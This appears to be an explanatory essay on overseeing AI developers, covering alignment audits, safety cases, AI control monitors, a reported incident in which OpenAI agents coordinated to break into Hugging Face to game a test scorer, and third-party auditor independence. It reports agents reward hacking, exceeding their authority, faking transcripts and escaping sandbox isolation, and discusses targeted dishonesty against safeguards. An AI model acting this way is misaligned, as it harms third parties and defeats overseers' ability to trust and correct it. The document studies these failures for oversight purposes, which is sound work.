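It is less clear how well these methods would work on an aim that nobody planted. The invented documents described the biases in plain English, so a team that searched the training data could read about them. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right without any document describing that aim. An auditor who looked through its training levels might notice that the coin was always at the end, but this would show only that two objectives fitted the training, not which one the agent had learned.

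The teams also had good reason to think there was something to find, and Anthropic could tell them whether they were right. With an ordinary model, an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the search wasn't good enough. More exercises of this kind could show how often auditors miss a planted aim, but that rate would apply to ordinary models only if unplanted aims are about as easy to find.

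Auditors can still check a suspicion without an answer key. If they suspect a model has learned an unintended aim, they can look for a situation where that aim and the intended one would lead to different actions, and see what the model does. Moving the coin was such a check. Auditors have to think of the right suspicion first, and if the model recognises tests, the situation also has to look like ordinary use.

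## How should overseers decide that an AI system is good enough?

Somebody has to decide whether a company may go on training a model, use it or release it, and the evidence will be incomplete however many suspicions auditors check. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long had the same problem. They often ask the operator for a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer of a safety case has to explain why the test results are good enough, not just list them as in a test report.

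### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a bank wants an AI model to repair its software. The safety case starts with a claim that names the system, the use, the harm and the limit. For example, the claim might be that this version of the model, working inside the bank's closed network, has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending customers' records outside it over the next six months. "The model is safe" is too vague, because two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it was true.

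The argument divides this claim into smaller ones that people can check separately. The bank might argue that the network has no route to the outside, that a monitor would detect the model looking for one, and that staff would then stop it in time. Each of these claims needs evidence. Hired hackers can attack the network, engineers can stage attempts and count how many the monitor detects, and managers can time how long the night shift takes to answer an alarm.

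The bank's argument is about control. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists three alternatives. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or, for very powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is probably the easiest of these to test, but it is also the first to stop being a sound argument, because each more capable model weakens it.

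A reviewer has to consider how the smaller claims combine. If the main claim needs four others to be true, and she is 95% sure of each, she can be only about 81% sure of all four, assuming her doubts are independent. Safeguards that back each other up can be more reliable together than any one of them is alone. Four that each fail one time in 10 would all fail together only once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. But if something such as a stolen administrator's password disables all four one time in 100, the chance of total failure is about 1 in 100, and improving any single safeguard hardly changes it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails. How much protection the extra layers add depends on whether they fail for different reasons.

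A safety case also needs to list the conditions under which it lapses. The bank's case lapses if the bank updates the model, connects it to email or discovers a hole in the network. The model should then stop work until somebody writes a new case. Otherwise people will keep relying on an argument about a system that no longer exists.

A safety case does not guarantee that anyone thought hard about safety. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who produced the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They looked for support for that assumption and left many hazards unresolved.

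### Two safety cases with different standards

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute took on a much harder claim in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The staff may be unable to judge its work, so the company trains it through debate. Two copies of the system argue about an answer in front of a judge, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The researchers hope that people can recognise a flaw once somebody points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves.

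The argument rests on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at debating.
2. An agent that is good at debating is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The first claim could be false if training never tried the best arguments, so the sketch requires guarantees about how thoroughly the agent explored. The company supports the third claim by continuing to train the agent while it works. Several of these steps depend on research problems that the paper identifies as unsolved, so the sketch is a plan for a safety case and nobody could use it yet to approve a real model.

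One standard of adequacy is an error rate low enough for the setting to tolerate. Whether a rate is tolerable depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose an AI agent produces 1,000 results a month for a company, 1% of them are dishonest, and the company adopts a faulty safeguard only if three separate results about it are all false. If the false results occur at random, the chance of this for any one safeguard is one in a million. If the agent chooses where to be dishonest, it can use three of its ten false results on the same safeguard. A mostly honest agent is therefore good enough only if its remaining dishonesty isn't targeted.

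OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a different standard for the narrower decision of whether to start or continue a reinforcement learning run on the company's most advanced models. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any such run continues. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

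*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The training team has to make a case that covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to reply. Such a challenge might have helped with the Nimrod. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time.

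The vetoes make the procedure cautious. If three reviewers each spot half of all bad cases independently, together they stop 87.5% of them. If each also wrongly rejects a tenth of good cases, together they reject 27%. But three executives of the same company, reading the same document under the same commercial pressure, won't be independent, so the gain from having three is smaller.

OpenAI's standard is mainly procedural. It depends on whether the right people, having heard the objections, are satisfied that the protections suit the model's abilities and access, whereas the debate sketch's standard depends on how often the agent is dishonest. OpenAI's standard is more practical, because nobody can currently calculate the chance of a disaster during a training run, but two companies could follow the same procedure and accept very different risks.

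OpenAI seems to have used another standard, comparison with a baseline, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest about what it had done than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to exceed its authority. This standard was strict enough to stop the release, but it would not have stopped a new model that was exactly as bad as the old one.

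### Leaving the model's reasoning out of the reward

Belenky and colleagues found that cheating is much easier to detect when a model's written reasoning is visible. OpenAI recommends hiding this reasoning from automated graders, the programs that decide the reward, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If the reasoning becomes a training target, it gradually stops being good evidence of whether the model is cheating.

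When graders ignore a model's written reasoning, a model that considers cheating but submits an honest answer gets the same reward as one that never considered it. Developers give up a chance to discourage such thoughts so that they can keep seeing them. They can still lower the reward for cheating in a model's actions and repair the training tasks that rewarded cheating, and OpenAI recommends both.

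A monitor can't be kept completely separate from the process that produces the model, because there is no point in having one if nobody acts on its alarms. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that sets off the fewest alarms. By Yudkowsky's measure, that is about 3.3 bits of selection for fewer alarms. This is far less pressure than directly rewarding the model for avoiding alarms over a long training run, but a developer who does it for every model should trust a quiet monitor a little less each time.

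### What the Hugging Face attack revealed

Tests examine the possibilities that testers have thought of. OpenAI's testers had not planned for what happened in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

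The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that they were trying to get the scorer to accept cheats. This was reward hacking on a much larger scale than a boat circling for points, and it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. However, one agent decided to take no part because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage that a reader quoted under the report's LessWrong copy.

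OpenAI ran each agent in a separate sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program from everything else, but the assumption that the agents were isolated proved false. Any safety argument that relied on the sandboxes alone was therefore wrong, as OpenAI now accepts. It has since disconnected its most advanced training from the live internet, and it continually has its own models try to break out.

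The failure also undermines the statistics of testing. An evaluator who believes 1,200 agents are working separately may treat their results as 1,200 independent trials. If the agents are sharing what they learn, the number of independent trials could be close to one. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined had been faked, so the records of what the agents did weren't fully reliable either. OpenAI's new guidelines call for storing transcripts in a form that nobody can alter.

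One incident refutes a claim that something can't happen, but incident counts are poor evidence of how often it does. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation, and any such count depends on how hard a company looks. A developer that notices 90% of its 50 incidents reports 45, so it looks less safe than one that notices 10% of its 200 and reports 20.

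An incident is more informative if investigators can find its cause. METR, which employs two of the three investigators, wants independent researchers to look for causes routinely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions they should answer, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's guidelines mention that researchers can retrain a model without the suspected ingredient, or restart it many times from a recorded point and count how often it misbehaves.

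The July investigators had six days on the premises. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that they had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. Their account of the aims of the agents under investigation is the best available, but it is an interpretation of what those agents wrote, and other agents did part of the interpreting.

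### Auditors who depend on the firms they check

An overseer is also a process set up to achieve a goal, so one can judge it by the same standards. The Indian state of Gujarat offers unusually good evidence. It required polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

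*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that the old auditing system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for dust and soot, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Even if all 7 plants they reported in every 100 were in breach, so were 52 of the 93 they passed. At best, a clean report therefore lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the limit from 59% to 56%.

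The researchers worked with the state's regulator for two years and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. Under this system, the regulator's side picked each plant's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors later repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

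Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The fall in emissions is the more important result because the goal was cleaner air, and more honest reports alone would only have improved measurement.

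The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment, repeat visits or the bonus caused most of the effect. Honest reports also had consequences in this setting, because the regulator could close a plant that polluted badly enough. Still, Duflo and colleagues randomised real firms and measured the final outcome, which very few studies of oversight have done.

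### The rules for auditing AI developers

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law covers developers of the most advanced models. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, starting in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). They must also write and publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

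On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of them.

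| | Gujarat's new system | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Chance | The developer | The developer |
| What does the auditor check? | Measured pollution | Compliance | Whether controls are "operating as intended" |
| Who gets the findings? | The regulator | The public, at least in part | The company's board committee |
| What if the company fails? | Penalties, up to closure | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No legal penalty |

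Both American arrangements let the developer pick its own auditor, as Gujarat's old system did, and that was the feature that mattered most. The Illinois law does more to limit the damage this can cause. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions rules on what auditors can see and what must be published. But for a developer just above the revenue threshold, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

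Another problem with the accord's wording is that a company decides what its own controls are intended to do. A monitor that its designers expected to catch one hack in ten is operating as intended if it catches one in ten. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves.

Since October, most of the change has come from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards models for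 subverting human control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI itself uses the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These points closely resemble the smaller claims of a safety case, but outsiders will check them.

Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the terms, which are narrower than the promise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study one large training run. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom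 OpenAI had recently fired, and who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report, said the arrangement would make it easy to hide things.

Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they interview. This is a weaker form of the conflict of interest in Gujarat, where the factories also controlled who examined them. The right to publish the limits of an assessment lets readers discount a clean report from an auditor who wasn't allowed to look, but they still can't know what the auditor would have found.

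A public body could apply Gujarat's remedy to AI by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, but rewarding them for accuracy would be harder. An inspector can check an earlier reading by putting a probe in a factory's chimney, but nobody has a comparable instrument for a model's aims. One substitute would be to plant faults in some models and see which auditors find them, as Anthropic did in its auditing exercise.

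An auditor's success rate on planted faults would show how far a clean report should lower the estimated chance of a serious fault. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has one. If the auditor finds 90% of such faults and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers the chance to about 2%. If she finds only 30%, it lowers the chance to about 15%. If she approves every model, the chance stays at 20%. Like Anthropic's exercise, this calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

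Two further proposals concern who should set the threshold. Zvi says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint body for safety standards by early 2027. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each agreed level of capability. At the first level, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI finds harder as models become more capable.

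OpenAI suggests basing these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word or word piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without reaching the next level. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

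### Is the organisation itself adequate?

Even a good audit covers a particular model or set of controls, but the people who run the project will make many decisions that no auditor sees. In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote a list of what he thought a project would need if it was building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most kinds of thinking. He published it as Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. The dimensions are:

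- **Trustworthy command.** The people who control the project, legally and in practice, can be trusted with it.
- **Research closure.** The project can keep its discoveries from spreading.
- **Operational security.** It can protect its systems from theft and unauthorised use.
- **Commitment to the common good.** Its leaders and staff are credibly committed to benefiting everyone.
- **Alignment mindset.** Its leaders treat making the system do what they intend as the main difficulty, and expect it to be hard.
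- **Sufficient resources.** It has the money, staff and computing power to stay at the front of the field.

For each dimension, he describes levels ranging from a token effort through adequate to one he labels unrealistic. An adequate alignment mindset includes writing down the assumptions on which safety depends and monitoring whether they are still true. A safety case needs both practices so that people can notice when it no longer holds.

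The distinction between legal and practical control has proved important. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A reviewer who had read only the company's rules would have been wrong about who was in charge.

Closure is the dimension most open to objection. A project that shares nothing is hard to steal from, but it is also hard to check, and its leaders may be the only people who know whether they are trustworthy. Yudkowsky could reply that a project can keep secrets from rivals and still admit auditors who promise confidentiality. The dispute over OpenAI's assessors is about this trade-off between secrecy and outside checks. The demand for resources also has a drawback, because a project that spends heavily to stay ahead gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

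A more basic difficulty is that all six describe an organisation's character and means, not its results. Judging a project by them is a kind of adequacy argument, and nobody knows how often it would give the wrong answer. Only a handful of projects are at the frontier, and none has built the kind of system he had in mind, so there are no outcomes to compare the scores with. The list is probably better at ruling projects out than at approving them. A developer with poor security is likely to fail even if its intentions are good, but one that scores well on everything might still fail because the technical problem is too hard.

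People with experience of the developers have raised similar concerns. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* describes the resignation of David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backups for every human mistake. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, a physicist whose former colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles is more doubtful about borrowing those methods. He thinks people already trying to write detailed specifications for AGI are wasting their time. But he sees some truth in the comparison with high-reliability engineering, and considers it a criticism of OpenAI and every other group racing to build AGI.
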